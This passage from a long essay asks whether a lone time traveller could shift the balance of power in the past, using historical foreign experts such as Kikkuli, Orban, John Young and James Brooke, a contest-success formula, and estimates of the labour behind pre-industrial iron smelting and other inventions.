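A real mathematician, Gerbert of Aurillac, did rise from obscure birth to become pope in 999, during Cowen's chosen period. He had studied in Catalonia and taught arithmetic with counters that carried Arabic numerals. But he was a native, a monk and a good Latinist, and he owed his election to an emperor he had tutored. The numerals also spread slowly. Three centuries later, the money-changers' guild in Florence still forbade its members to use them in their accounts.

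Arithmetic makes a newcomer employable but does not make a king stronger than his neighbours, whereas codebreaking could. One of Cowen's readers suggested becoming a king's cryptographer. The basic method, which requires only a pen, is to count how often each sign appears in a secret letter and match the most common signs with the most common letters of the language. Scholars in Baghdad knew this in the ninth century, but Europeans apparently did not until much later. It would have been of limited use in 1000, when few European rulers wrote in cipher, but very valuable by 1500.

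Hygiene also needs few tools, and another reader claimed that clean camps alone would more than halve a medieval army's casualties. The figure is a guess, but disease did kill more soldiers than battle in most wars before the twentieth century. People would be hard to persuade, though. In 1847 the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis made staff at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths among the mothers fell from about one in ten to one or two in a hundred. Many of his colleagues still rejected his explanation. A commander could order soldiers to dig latrines without caring why it worked, but the newcomer would first have to convince the commander to give the order.

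The most impressive counterexample among the replies to Cowen was Jean Laborde, a Frenchman who reached Madagascar in the 1830s and worked for its queen, Ranavalona I. According to a reader on Marginal Revolution, he had a technical encyclopedia, blacksmith's tools and some craft skills, and within six years he had trained local workers to run blast furnaces, a glassworks, a musket factory and a cannon foundry. If that is even roughly correct, one person can bring a great deal of industry to a place that lacks it.

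But Laborde grew up in the early nineteenth century, when ironmasters still used charcoal, water wheels and hand tools. He knew how to build a furnace from stone and timber because people at home were still doing it, whereas a steel engineer from 2020 has probably never seen it done. Laborde also had the queen's support and a workforce that the reader put at ten thousand. Most of the workers were forced to work and hated it, and they wrecked the factories when he lost the queen's favour.

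## The case that a newcomer matters through a ruler who employs him

Laborde could build so much in Madagascar because a queen gave him land, money and labour. Several people who have discussed the time traveller think every newcomer would need somebody like her. They think a lone expert could decide a contest between two rulers of about equal strength, but they don't expect him to rule. This is a weaker claim than Kokotajlo's, because most of the power goes to the patron. It also answers part of Cowen's objection, since a king already has the smiths, soldiers and spare grain that make an expert's knowledge worth paying for.

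The commenter on Grace's essay who chose Venice or Japan doubted that a newcomer could succeed without political power behind them. Friendship with a great ruler would bring money, troops and workshops from the start. The ruler would also handle the politics, which the commenter expected a technically minded newcomer to do badly. Another commenter complained that the discussion had been mostly about blacksmithing, when Grace had asked about social power. This person thought the hard questions were who already held power, why they held it, and how a stranger could form a relationship with them.

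A reader on Marginal Revolution laid out the steps in more detail. The newcomer enters a noble's household and tells him about the trebuchet, a siege engine that throws stones with a long pivoting arm. He wins his first commission by building a small working model. He then moves from patron to patron until he serves a king or the pope, and leaves dangerous work such as casting cannon to craftsmen used to handling hot metal. The reader thought this would pay better than bookkeeping, because medieval rulers spent about ten times as much on war as on anything that needed a clerk.

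The same reader suggested giving William of Normandy as much money as possible. This would be a good investment, because William conquered England in 1066, but he did it without a time traveller. A newcomer who joined him might therefore grow rich and change very little, and the same applies to joining any ruler chosen because he is known to have won. To change the outcome in 1066, the newcomer would have to join Harold, the English king who lost, and hope that the help was enough.

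### A small edge between equals

Economists who study conflict often use a simple formula for the chance that one side beats another. If A and B are the strengths of the two sides, A's chance of winning is

A^m / (A^m + B^m)

The number m measures how strongly an advantage in strength affects the outcome. When m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. When m is large, the stronger side nearly always wins. Gordon Tullock popularised the formula around 1980 in work on how firms compete for government favours.

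Suppose two kings are equally strong, and a newcomer makes one of them 20 per cent stronger. At m = 1, that king's chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent, which he might not notice. At m = 10, it rises to 86 per cent, because his odds of winning are 1.2 to the tenth power, or about six to one.

The same gain does little for a king whose rival is ten times stronger. At m = 1, his chance rises from 9 to 11 per cent. At m = 10, it rises from about one in ten billion to about six. Whatever m is, he would need to become ten times stronger to reach even odds.

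These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured m for a Bronze Age war or knows how much a better siege engine adds to an army's strength. m is probably higher for a long war than for one battle because luck tends to even out over time, though a fever that kills the king can still undo an army's advantage.

The formula also shows when Kokotajlo's compounding would work. Suppose a king fights five neighbours, each as strong as he is at the start, one at a time, and adds each loser's whole strength to his own. At m = 10, his chance of beating all five is about 50 per cent without the newcomer and 86 per cent with the 20 per cent gain. Nearly all the danger is in the first war, because after winning it he has at least twice the strength of the next opponent. At m = 1, the newcomer raises his chance of beating all five only from 17 to 19 per cent.

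So where strength matters a lot, one well-timed improvement could have very large effects. But the neighbours may not fight the king one at a time. If the remaining four unite after the first war, the improved king's chance of beating them at m = 10 is less than one in a hundred. He would need diplomacy to keep them apart, and the newcomer probably couldn't help much with that.

### Getting into a ruler's service

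All this assumes that a ruler will listen to the newcomer. One reader on Marginal Revolution argued that Europe around the year 1000 had no social mobility, that nobles would quickly recognise an impostor, that kings did not choose nobodies as advisers, and that fighting men would kill anyone who threatened their position. This reader thought the newcomer should go to the merchants of Flanders, Champagne or northern Italy, keep their books, and perhaps marry into a trading family.

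Bronze Age kings were more open to foreign experts, but usually to those another king had sent. In *Beyond Amarna* (2023), Gestoso Singer describes kings lending each other physicians, sculptors, exorcists and readers of omens. Both courts gained prestige from these loans. The king of Ugarit, a port in Syria, asked the pharaoh for a physician because his own palace had none.

The host was supposed to send the expert home but did not always do so. The Hittite king Hattusili III acknowledged in a letter to the king of Babylonia that his own brother had detained a Babylonian physician and an exorcist. Another Babylonian physician, Rabâ-ša-Marduk, lived among the Hittites for a long time and married a woman of the royal family. When Ramesses II agreed to send a doctor to a king in Anatolia, he also demanded the return of two he had sent earlier.

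These experts lived well, but nobody has shown that any of them changed the balance of power. Sculptors brought new styles. A physician might have mattered a great deal by keeping a good general alive, but we can't know whether one did. Some requests were beyond any doctor. When Hattusili wanted help for a sister who hoped to have a child at fifty or sixty, Ramesses implied that no physician could manage it and suggested an appeal to the gods.

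A ruler who hires a stranger has to tell an expert from a fraud. The Bronze Age kings could rely on a fellow king's recommendation, but nobody could recommend a time traveller, so the model trebuchet is a sensible idea. Nobody would write to ask for the traveller's return either. Gestoso Singer quotes the anthropologist David Graeber's remark that ancient hosts honoured a guest for only so long, and a guest who stayed on eventually became a subordinate. A traveller with no home to return to would probably become a subordinate quickly.

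### Kikkuli and the Hittite chariots

Rulers also employed foreigners who could strengthen their armies, and these cases test the view better. The table lists some of them, along with the physicians and two men whose careers turned out very differently from the rest.

| Newcomer and date | What he brought | Patron | Who ruled afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kikkuli, about 1400 BC | Training programme for chariot horses | Probably a Hittite king | The Hittite kings |
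| Visiting physicians, 1300s and 1200s BC | Drugs and healing rituals | Hittite and other courts | The same royal families |
| Ala al-Din and Ismail, 1271 | Heavy trebuchets | Kublai Khan | Kublai |
| Orban, 1452 | Very large cannon | Sultan Mehmed II | Mehmed |
| William Adams, 1600 | Navigation and shipbuilding | Tokugawa Ieyasu of Japan | Ieyasu's family |
| John Young and Isaac Davis, 1790 | Skill with cannon and muskets | Kamehameha of Hawaii | Kamehameha and his heirs |
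| Charlie Savage, 1808 | Muskets | Naulivou of Bau, in Fiji | Naulivou, then his brother |
| James Brooke, 1839 | Armed schooner and crew | Hashim, a prince of Brunei | Brooke and his family |

Kikkuli is the nearest thing to a Bronze Age time traveller with military knowledge. Excavators at the Hittite capital found his instructions on clay tablets in 1906 and 1907. According to Archaeology's *The Story of the Horse*, he introduced himself as a horse trainer from Mitanni, a kingdom in what is now northern Syria and south-eastern Turkey.

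His programme lasted 184 days. As Demirel describes in *Horses in Hittite Society* (2025), the grooms fed the horses wheat, barley and hay at regular hours, washed them in the river several times a day, and combined short sprints with long runs. They sometimes withheld water for a day to harden the animals, and gave them salt water to replace what they lost in sweat. In the early 1990s the Australian scholar Ann Nyland tried the whole programme on Arabian horses and judged it better than modern training in some respects.

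Fitter horses would have been valuable to a Hittite king. Enemies of the young king Mursili II taunted him for having fewer chariots than his father, so rulers evidently counted chariots when they judged each other's strength. Demirel thinks Hittite victories strongly suggest that systematic breeding and training gave the Hittites an important advantage. But Demirel is inferring the cause from the success, and no one credits the training in any surviving battle report.

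There are good reasons to doubt that Kikkuli made a decisive difference. The peoples around the Hittites already fought from chariots, and the Mitannians were known as expert horse trainers, as Horowitz notes in *Forgotten Kingdom* (2021). The Assyrians also had training manuals. De Ridder (2022) describes texts on when to feed horses, how far to run them and how to rest them afterwards, and finds Kikkuli's instructions a useful comparison because they cover similar subjects.

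The Hittite king Suppiluliuma I defeated Mitanni in the fourteenth century BC and made what was left of it a dependent state. If horse training had decided such wars, Mitanni should have won, since it had the famous trainers. Kikkuli may have helped the Hittites catch up, which could be enough between near-equals, but they might equally have won without him. Historians cannot be sure that he worked at the Hittite court, since scribes could have copied his instructions from somewhere else.

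If he did work there, the king soon needed him less. Once the grooms knew the programme and the scribes had written it down, the king could have dismissed him and kept the horses just as fit.

### Engineers at two sieges

The Marginal Revolution reader's trebuchet has a real precedent. From 1268 Kublai Khan's army besieged Xiangyang and Fancheng, twin cities on opposite banks of the Han river. The cities guarded the way into southern China, which the Song dynasty still ruled. After about three years Kublai asked his nephew Abaqa, the Mongol ruler of Persia, for men who could build heavy stone-throwing engines. Chinese armies had used trebuchets for well over a thousand years, but teams of men pulled the arm down with ropes. The new engines used a falling weight instead and could throw a stone of about ninety kilograms. Fancheng fell early in 1273, and Xiangyang's commander surrendered in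 March.

Everyone who told the story agreed that the engines came from foreigners, but they disagreed about which foreigners. In *The Book of Ser Marco Polo*, Polo described stones "crashing and smashing through everything" and townspeople who did not know what to do, and he credited his own family with the engines. In the notes, the editor compares this with the account of the Persian historian Rashid al-Din, in which an engineer from Damascus or Baalbek had three sons who built seven great engines with their workmen.

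Chinese historians named two Muslims, Ala al-Din and Ismail. Encyclopaedia Iranica traces Ala al-Din to Mayyafariqin, in what is now south-eastern Turkey, and Ismail possibly to Shiraz. *Sino-Western Contacts* says both came from Baghdad and treats their names as proof that Polo's story is false. The story also conflicts with the dates, since Polo did not reach China until about 1275.

Encyclopaedia Iranica describes the two engineers as central to the successful siege. They may well have been central to how it ended, but they probably did not determine who won. By common estimates, Kublai had around a hundred thousand men outside Xiangyang, and the garrison had perhaps eight thousand. His forces had also cut the city off from most of its supplies. He would probably have taken it eventually, so the engineers more likely saved him months or years than prevented his defeat. They and their families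 did well out of it. Ala al-Din died in 1312 with many honours, and his son inherited his post, but neither ever had an independent army.

Orban, a gun-founder from Hungary, had a similar effect at Constantinople. In 1452 he offered his services to the Byzantine emperor, who could not afford to keep him. Orban then went to the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II, who was preparing to attack the city. The Byzantine chronicler Doukas wrote that a quarter of what the sultan paid would have kept Orban in Constantinople. For Mehmed, Orban cast a bronze gun about eight metres long. It fired stone balls weighing around half a tonne, but only about seven times a day. The city fell on 29 May 1453, after a siege of fifty-three days.

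Mehmed had perhaps eighty thousand men and the emperor about seven thousand, but Constantinople had some of the strongest walls in the world. Suppose, again for illustration, that the walls made each defender worth ten attackers. The defenders would then count as seventy thousand, and at m = 5 Mehmed's chance of winning would be about 66 per cent. If the guns cut that ten-to-one ratio by a third, his chance would rise to 94 per cent. An obstacle can therefore make a small army nearly a match for a much larger one, and a newcomer who removes it can matter a lot.

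Historians doubt that Orban was decisive. The Ottomans already had other cannon and other founders, and the smaller guns, which fired more often, did much of the damage. The defenders filled the gaps in the walls each night with earth and timber. According to some accounts, the great gun cracked early in the siege. In the final assault, the defence collapsed after the Genoese commander Giovanni Giustiniani was wounded and left the wall. Mehmed might have taken the city without Orban, or he might have given up, as his father had in 1422.

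Both sieges fit poorly with the idea that newcomers decide contests between equal powers. Experts who can choose their employer tend to work for whoever pays most, and the richest ruler is often already the strongest. Orban offered his services to the weaker side first but ended up working for the stronger one. The market for experts may therefore widen differences in power more often than it reverses them.

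### Castaways in Hawaii and Fiji

Castaways cannot choose their employer so easily. In 1790 Kamehameha ruled only part of the island of Hawaii, while Kahekili, the ruler of Maui, controlled most of the other islands. That year a chief on Hawaii seized a small American schooner, the *Fair American*, in revenge for an earlier insult. He and his men killed everybody aboard except Isaac Davis, a Welsh sailor. John Young, the English boatswain of another ship, happened to be ashore, and Kamehameha stopped him from returning to his ship so that he could not tell his captain about the attack. Kamehameha kept both men, the schooner and its guns.

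Young and Davis fired a cannon for him on Maui later in 1790, in a battle he won overwhelmingly. They also taught his men to use firearms. By 1795 he had conquered every major island except Kauai, whose king accepted his authority in 1810. The Hawaiian monarchy lasted until 1893.

This is the best example of a newcomer tipping the balance between local rivals, but several other things helped Kamehameha. In 1790 an eruption of Kilauea killed part of a rival's army. After Kahekili died in 1794, his brother and son went to war with each other. Kamehameha was also a capable general who could raise thousands of warriors. Historians disagree about how much of his success was due to the guns.

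When the fleets of Maui and Kauai attacked him in 1791, both sides had cannon and foreign gunners. In the contest formula, a gain of 20 per cent on each side leaves the odds unchanged. The gunners on the losing side are now almost unknown, although they may have been as good as Young and Davis.

Charlie Savage, probably a Swede, had a similar career in Fiji. In 1808 he survived the wreck of an American ship, the *Eliza*, and took some of its muskets to Bau, a tiny island competing with several neighbouring states. He fought for its chief, Naulivou, who gave him high-ranking wives. In one often repeated story, Savage shot so many defenders of a village that the rest piled up the bodies and hid behind them. Within a few decades Bau was the strongest state in Fiji.

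Savage's importance is even harder to judge than Young's. Bau was gaining ground before he arrived, and it had excellent canoes and useful allies. Muskets were still few, slow to load, and often misfired in the damp. Many of the stories come from European traders and missionaries who wrote years later and were inclined to credit a European. Savage also had little time to do more. In 1813 he joined some sandalwood traders in a fight on another island, and the defenders killed him.

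### The newcomers whom history forgot

William Adams had a better patron than Savage and lived longer, but had less effect. He was the English pilot of a Dutch ship that reached Japan in April 1600 with a sick and starving crew. Tokugawa Ieyasu, the most powerful lord in the country, imprisoned him, then made him an adviser. Adams built two European-style ships, interpreted for foreign merchants and taught Ieyasu some geometry. Ieyasu gave him an estate and samurai rank, but for years refused to let him go home.

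None of this had much effect on who held power. In October 1600 Ieyasu won the battle that made him master of Japan, mainly because several enemy commanders stayed out of the fighting or changed sides. He may have had some guns from Adams's ship, but he did not need them. After Ieyasu died in 1616, his son had less use for Adams and restricted foreign trade. In the 1630s the government banned Japanese people from sailing abroad, so knowing how to build ocean-going ships had little value.

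Adams is famous because he wrote letters and became a lord. Most foreigners who reached a strange country with useful skills left no record, especially those who died soon after arriving. Archibald Campbell, a Scottish sailor who lived in Hawaii in 1809 and 1810, reported that nearly sixty white people were at one time living on Oahu alone. Most worked as carpenters, sailors or labourers, and several drank heavily. Young and Davis were exceptional even in a place where a ruler wanted foreign help and people could see what muskets did.

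For earlier periods we do not have even a rough count of the foreign experts who tried to help a ruler win. Suppose historians know of five who succeeded. A newcomer's chances would look very good if only ten had tried, but very poor if a thousand had. We can't tell from the surviving stories which number is closer, so they can show that success was possible but not that it was likely.

Success also affects how people divide the credit. Chinese historians wrote biographies of Ala al-Din and Ismail because the siege of Xiangyang succeeded, and Polo wanted his family to get the credit for that victory. Some useful newcomers must have been forgotten, since kings liked to credit their own courage or the gods. But history has probably lost far more newcomers who failed.

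### How James Brooke became a ruler

Nearly all these men served rulers who stayed firmly in charge, but James Brooke did not. He was a former officer of the East India Company who had inherited about £30,000 and spent part of it on an armed schooner, the *Royalist*. In 1839 he reached Sarawak, on the north-west coast of Borneo, which belonged to the sultan of Brunei. The sultan's kinsman Hashim had been trying without success to put down a rebellion there.

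Brooke came back in 1840, and his crew and guns helped Hashim defeat the rebels. He then persuaded Hashim to spare their lives, which gained him supporters among them. Hashim had promised him the government of Sarawak but kept delaying, so in 1841 Brooke trained the schooner's guns on Hashim's residence and landed armed men, and Hashim appointed him. The sultan confirmed it the next year in return for an annual payment. Brooke, his nephew and his great-nephew ruled Sarawak for about a century, until the family gave it to Britain in 1946.

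People in Borneo had used cannon and muskets for generations, so Brooke's technological lead was not unusually large. Kamehameha's warriors had met firearms only recently, yet Young gained only an appointment, while Brooke gained a country. The outcomes seem to have differed because of what each man could do without his patron.

Brooke owned the ship, paid the crew and could leave whenever he liked. Hashim could not take his guns and had no other help nearby. Young had no ship, and the cannon he fired belonged to Kamehameha. Orban could have refused to cast another gun, but he could not have taken the first one with him, and Mehmed had tens of thousands of soldiers.

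Brooke also had outside support. From 1843 British warships attacked his enemies along the coast, and in 1846 they captured Brunei's capital after the sultan had Hashim killed. Critics in Britain argued that some of the people Brooke called pirates were simply his opponents. Historians still argue about that, and about how far he could have got alone. He nearly lost everything in 1857, when Chinese gold miners attacked his capital and burned his house, and he escaped by swimming across a creek. His nephew drove the miners out with a large force of local warriors, so by then Brooke had his own followers as well as outside support.

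Hashim's weakness mattered at least as much. He faced rebels in Sarawak and rivals at the court in Brunei, and he could not govern the province he gave away. A stronger ruler would have had Brooke killed or sent him away rather than let him take over. But a weak patron is a risk for a newcomer with no force of his own, because the patron's enemies may destroy them both. Adams would probably have been killed if his patron had been as weak as Hashim.

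Patrons could also dismiss experts who became too ambitious. In 1857 Laborde joined a plot to replace Queen Ranavalona with her son. She discovered it and expelled him, despite everything he had built for her. Young, who was more careful, governed the island of Hawaii for about ten years, married Kamehameha's niece, and had a granddaughter who became queen. Davis also rose high, but he died of poison in 1810, apparently because he had warned the king of Kauai that some of Kamehameha's chiefs planned to murder him.

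A newcomer without a ship might try to stay valuable by keeping secrets. Campbell offered to make a loom so that Kamehameha could produce his own sailcloth, and asked the king's carpenter, another foreigner, to build it. The carpenter refused at first, because he thought Hawaiians should not learn anything that would make them independent of foreigners. Secrecy might have protected his job, but a ruler cannot equip a large army using a skill that only one man knows, and he loses the skill if that man dies. To change the balance of power, the newcomer usually has to teach others what he knows. After that, he has to rely on the ruler's gratitude or offer something new. Cortés avoided this problem because he commanded his own soldiers and relied on local allies without entering their service.

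## Whether inventions can be rebuilt without the tools that made them

A newcomer who can't make anything useful has little to offer a patron and no hope of conquering anyone. Grace and Kokotajlo disagree most directly about how much a newcomer could make from memory with pre-industrial tools. This can't be tested directly, but several people have tried to draw, design or build familiar things without the usual help, and a Spanish shipbuilder had to do so during a war.

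Making an iron spearhead requires both tools and tacit knowledge. The smith needs iron, charcoal, bellows, tongs, a hammer and an anvil, the charcoal burner needs an axe, and the miner needs a pick. This tool dependence is fairly mild, because stone or bronze tools would do for most of the work. The tacit knowledge is a bigger problem, since the smith has to judge from the colour of the metal when to strike it and when to put it back in the fire. A traveller could memorise the list of tools in an evening, but would need long practice to learn to judge the colour.

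### How well people understand bicycles

Grace's remark that modern people don't know what a bicycle looks like probably comes from *The science of cycology* (2006), by the psychologist Rebecca Lawson. Lawson gave volunteers an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. She also asked them to choose the correct position for each part from four pictures, in case they knew the answer but couldn't draw it. She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair the bicycle. The most common was running the chain round both wheels, which would make it stretch whenever the rider steered.

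| Group | Mistakes in the drawing | Mistakes with the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 81 ordinary people | 44% | 40% |
| 94 ordinary people, told to think about how the parts work | 60% | 55% |
| 68 cycling enthusiasts | 9% | 13% |
| 58 ordinary people who could look at a bicycle | 16% | 12% |

Nearly all the ordinary volunteers had learned to ride a bicycle. Telling them to think about how the parts work did not help. Lawson attributed most of the rise in mistakes to the group's larger share of women, who made about three times as many mistakes as men.

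These results are less discouraging for a time traveller than they look. About half of the ordinary volunteers got everything right, even though the test took only five to ten minutes. A few people mistakenly attached the pedals to the front wheel, but that would still have produced a usable machine. Makers built bicycles that way in the 1860s, as 99% Invisible's *The Safety Bicycle* recounts. The enthusiasts' low error rate suggests that a prepared traveller could easily get the design right.

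Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected under Grace's essay that a five-minute drawing is weak evidence of what a person could work out with more time. He was very confident that he could design a bicycle in a day or two of thinking and experimenting, without looking one up. Another commenter found this hard to believe, and they bet $500 at even odds. Habryka had some experience with bicycles, having changed a few chains and adjusted some brakes. He and a friend recorded themselves working out the design, and asked to test their ideas in 3D modelling software because there were real bicycles in the garden. The bettors could not tell whether the recordings showed enough detail, so they annulled the bet.

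The bet therefore settled nothing, and a win for Habryka would have been a modest result. His opponent said it would be far more surprising if he could build a reasonable bicycle in a month from hardware-store materials, but neither of them wanted to spend a month testing that. A good drawing can leave out a lot, and another commenter pointed out that a usable bicycle depends on ball bearings, which riders rarely see.

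A different commenter proposed a better experiment, in which two groups, one using modern tools and the other using old methods, would spend a week trying to make something familiar that they had never studied. The commenter expected the group using old methods to make an ugly but working version if the object was simple enough. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, though one designer came close by himself.

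### A toaster from raw materials

In *How I built a toaster*, the British designer Thomas Thwaites described taking apart one of the cheapest toasters he could buy. It cost £3.94 and contained about 400 parts made from more than a hundred materials. He had nine months to build his own, so he limited himself to steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel. According to The Independent's *How to make a toaster*, his rules required his version to look and work like the original, and required him to do everything himself, starting from raw materials.

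He broke the rules almost immediately. He collected iron ore from an old mine and read about smelting in a Renaissance handbook at the Science Museum's library. He made his furnace from a chimney pot and used hair-dryers and a leaf blower in place of bellows. It produced something like iron, but the metal shattered when he hammered it, according to Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience*. He then found a 2001 patent for smelting ore with microwaves, and went through three microwave ovens before he had enough metal. In Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering*, he said he had assumed smelting would be easy because people had done it for thousands of years.

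The other materials were not much easier to obtain. He used electricity to extract copper from the water in Welsh puddles. He wanted to make plastic from crude oil but ended up melting waste plastic, which he defended as a kind of mining, according to Next Nature's *How to grow your own toaster* (2009). The project cost him £1,187.54, about three hundred times the price of the original toaster. When he plugged his toaster into the mains, the heating element melted within seconds.

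The most relevant part of Thwaites's toaster project is his attempt to smelt iron. He was a designer with no training in metalwork, and he changed methods after one failure. He wrote in Make's *Smelting iron ore in a microwave* (2009) that he would probably have succeeded with the old method if he had tried a few more times. This suggests a milder lesson than the usual one, given in the introduction to his talk, that it takes an entire civilisation to build a toaster. The usual lesson is probably true of toasters, but a newcomer in the Bronze Age would have no reason to make one without electricity to run it.

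### Relearning how to smelt iron

How many attempts an inventor would need depends on tacit knowledge. Early smelters made iron without melting it. They heated ore and charcoal in a clay furnace to make a bloom, a spongy lump of iron mixed with slag, then hammered it into a bar. Two modern American smiths, Lee Sauder and Skip Williams, spent several years learning to do this. Kiel University's *Lee Sauder and Skip Williams Smelt Iron* reports that their early blooms were fist-sized at best and contained too much carbon.

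Sauder and Williams eventually found that they needed to blow in far more air. A little extra air made the carbon problem worse, and only a good deal more made it better, so a person who tried slightly more and then went back to the old setting would never have found the answer. Sauder and Williams already knew how to forge iron, had books about smelting and knew that it was possible. Kokotajlo would presumably say that people in that position were 99 per cent of the way to success, but they still had years of work to do.

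Their experience also supports Grace's claim about lost methods, although two determined smiths recovered this one in much less than a lifetime. Others now use it routinely. Wareham Forge (2014) describes a team of four who spent one day preparing tools, a second preparing ore, charcoal and the furnace, and a third smelting 31 kilograms of ore into a bloom. A traveller who trained with such a team for a year would avoid most early failures, though local ore and clay could still cause new ones.

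Skill with modern equipment is a poor substitute for training in the older methods. Even a small change to a tool can leave an expert unable to use it. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* describes how Destin Sandlin, an expert cyclist, could not ride a bicycle whose front wheel turned the opposite way from the handlebars until he had practised for about eight months. A modern steelworker who had never used charcoal would have much more to relearn.

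### Thirteen ships for a lake

The historical example that best supports Kokotajlo is Martín López, a shipbuilder in Cortés's army. In late 1520 Cortés needed ships to attack Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which stood on an island in a lake. López had already built sailing vessels there for the emperor Moctezuma, and Noticonquista (2020), a history project at Mexico's national university, notes that many local carpenters had helped him caulk them. He built the new fleet in Tlaxcala, the home of Cortés's most important allies, between October 1520 and the following February or March.

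Twelve of the ships were about 12 metres long, and the flagship was nearly 15. López's Tlaxcalan workers felled the trees, carried the timber to a river and shaped it into numbered beams and planks. Thousands of porters then carried the pieces about a hundred kilometres over the mountains to the lake, where workers assembled the ships. According to the historian Esteban Mira Caballos, the thirteen ships entered the water on 28 April 1521 and went into the siege alongside some two thousand canoes.

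Before the launch, the allies had to dig a canal from the shipyard to the lake. It was about 2.8 kilometres long and 3.7 metres wide and deep, and early accounts say forty thousand people worked on it for seven weeks. That number is hard to believe, because the digging would have removed about 37,000 cubic metres of earth, which 750 people could do in seven weeks if each moved one cubic metre a day. Perhaps most of the workers were cutting stone or controlling the water, or perhaps somebody exaggerated. A lone stranger could not pay even 750 workers for that long.

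Kokotajlo answered Grace's doubts about the bicycle with the example of López, who built ships, which are much more complicated than bicycles. He also conceded that López already had the most important components. The Spaniards had stripped their ships before scuttling them on the coast, and about a thousand porters carried the sails, rigging, nails and anchors inland. People in central Mexico worked copper and gold but had no iron, so López could not have replaced the nails locally. He might have used wooden pegs, local rope and stone anchors, but the work would have taken longer and the ships might have been worse.

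López's case is therefore good evidence that one specialist can direct a large foreign workforce in making something it has never made before. It is weaker evidence about time travellers, because he was building the kind of vessel he had always built, with tools he had always used and Spanish assistants. The Tlaxcalan carpenters were also highly skilled. A naval architect from 2020, who designs steel hulls on a computer, would have much less to teach them.

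The same army also tried to build a trebuchet, which its men knew only roughly. When gunpowder ran short during the siege, a soldier who had served in Italy persuaded Cortés that he could make one. The carpenters built it, but the first stone flew straight up and came down on the machine. The soldier knew that trebuchets worked and roughly what they looked like, and Kokotajlo's estimate implies that this knowledge should have left him very little to do.

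### What iron would cost a Bronze Age king

Suppose the newcomer learned to smelt before leaving and arrives in a Hittite-style palace kingdom around 1300 BC. The first questions are how much iron the king needs and how many people it would take to produce that much.

The historian Bret Devereaux described the stages of ancient iron production in *Collections*, a series of essays on his blog, ACOUP. He estimated that a Roman legion of about five thousand men carried roughly 44 tonnes of iron into battle. Making that much iron required about 540 tonnes of ore, 640 tonnes of charcoal and 4,600 tonnes of wood. Just cutting the wood and burning it into charcoal took about 80,000 working days.

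Kiel University's *Smelting Science* gives figures that fit these fairly well. Smelting takes at least as much charcoal as ore by weight, and only about 15 per cent of the wood ends up as charcoal. At that rate, 640 tonnes of charcoal would need about 4,300 tonnes of wood. Charcoal is very bulky, and a large smelting works soon uses up the woods around it, which take about thirty years to grow back. If a hectare of woodland held 150 tonnes of wood, a king equipping one legion a year would need about nine square kilometres of forest in rotation.

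But a Bronze Age king could start with less iron than a legion, which wore a lot of armour. Half a kilogram would make a spearhead and a knife, so five thousand men would need 2.5 tonnes. On Devereaux's ratios, producing that much iron takes about 31 tonnes of ore and 37 tonnes of charcoal. Making the charcoal would take around 4,500 working days, or a year's work for fifteen people working 300 days each.

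The smelting takes more work. At the same ratios, the 31 kilograms of ore in the Wareham Forge smelt would yield about 2.5 kilograms of finished iron, so the king needs a thousand such smelts. Each takes four people three days, or 12,000 working days in all. If forging each spearhead and knife took another three days, that would add 15,000. The total is about 31,500 working days, or just over a hundred people for a year, and a palace that fed thousands of workers could certainly spare them. Each kilogram would take about thirteen days' work. One commenter on Grace's essay claimed that a commoner's life savings would buy only about a kilogram of the first steel. That price seems far too high for plain iron, though good steel took more work.

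Training would take longer than the labour figures suggest. Suppose the newcomer spends two years adapting to the local ore and teaching the first crew, and each crew can teach one more every year. A crew that smelts a hundred times a year produces 250 kilograms of iron. There would be one crew in the first year of production, two in the second and four in the third, with the number continuing to double, so the king would have his 2.5 tonnes after about three and a half years of production, or five and a half years after the newcomer arrived.

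The king may gain little from iron. Plain iron is no harder than good bronze, so the new spears would be about as good as the old ones. The main benefit is that he no longer needs tin, and he may not have been short of it. The merchant ship that sank off Turkey carried enough metal to make about eleven tonnes of bronze. That would have supplied spearheads and knives of the same weight to 22,000 men, more than four times as many as the newcomer's entire project could equip.

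Iron would matter much more to a king whose enemies had blocked the tin route, or who wanted to give metal tools and weapons to people who had never had them. Iron became common in the Near East from about 1200 BC, but bronze remained in wide use long afterwards. Bronze founders already knew how to use moulds, so a newcomer might try casting iron instead, but this takes a hotter furnace, and the metal is too brittle for a sword unless the smith treats it further. An ACOUP essay describes how the Chinese cast iron at an early date.

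### Seven inventions in the same kingdom

The table extends this exercise to six more inventions, for a newcomer who has prepared well, speaks the language and already has the king's support. The entries are rough judgements, and the times could easily be wrong by half.

| Invention | Materials and skills | Could one person demonstrate it? | Time to reach useful numbers | Likely effect on war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
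| Iron smelting | Common ore, a lot of charcoal, practised crews | Yes, probably after some failures | Five or six years | Modest, unless tin is scarce |
| Stirrup | Leather, wood or bronze, and a firm saddle | Yes, within days | Months, but decades for good cavalry | Small at first |
| Crossbow | Skilled bow-makers, well-cast bronze triggers | Yes, within months | Two or three years | Large, especially in defending walls |
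| Gunpowder | Pure saltpetre, then strong gun barrels | A flash fairly soon, a gun much later | Ten years or more | Very large if the guns work |
| Paper | Plant fibre, clean water, fine screens | Yes, within weeks | Two or three years | Indirect, through better administration |
| Place-value arithmetic | Something to write on | Yes, in an afternoon | A year or two to train clerks | Slight |
| Basic hygiene | Spades, clean water, obedient soldiers | Only by comparing camps over time | One campaigning season | Moderate, larger in long sieges |

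The stirrup is very easy to make, but its military value is easy to overrate. In 1962 the historian Lynn White argued that it had transformed mounted combat and so helped to create feudal society, but most medieval historians now reject the strong version of his claim. Alexander the Great's cavalry won its battles without stirrups. In 1300 BC armies used horses mainly to pull chariots, so the king would need to breed stronger horses and train men to fight from their backs before stirrups made much difference.

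The crossbow looks like the best choice. Chinese armies used large numbers of them, with cast bronze triggers, by the fourth century BC. A Bronze Age palace already had bronze casters, bow-makers and joiners, so they would need few new tools to make one. If the king's workshop cast ten triggers a day, it could equip three thousand men in a year. A good archer needs years of training, but a farmer can learn to use a crossbow in a few weeks, which would help a king with many farmers and few archers. A crossbow is slow to reload, so the farmers would do better behind a wall than facing chariots in the open.

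The newcomer would have to know how the trigger works. It has several interlocking parts, and someone who had only seen one in a museum might remember it as poorly as Lawson's volunteers remembered a bicycle. Someone who had built a few at home would have no trouble.
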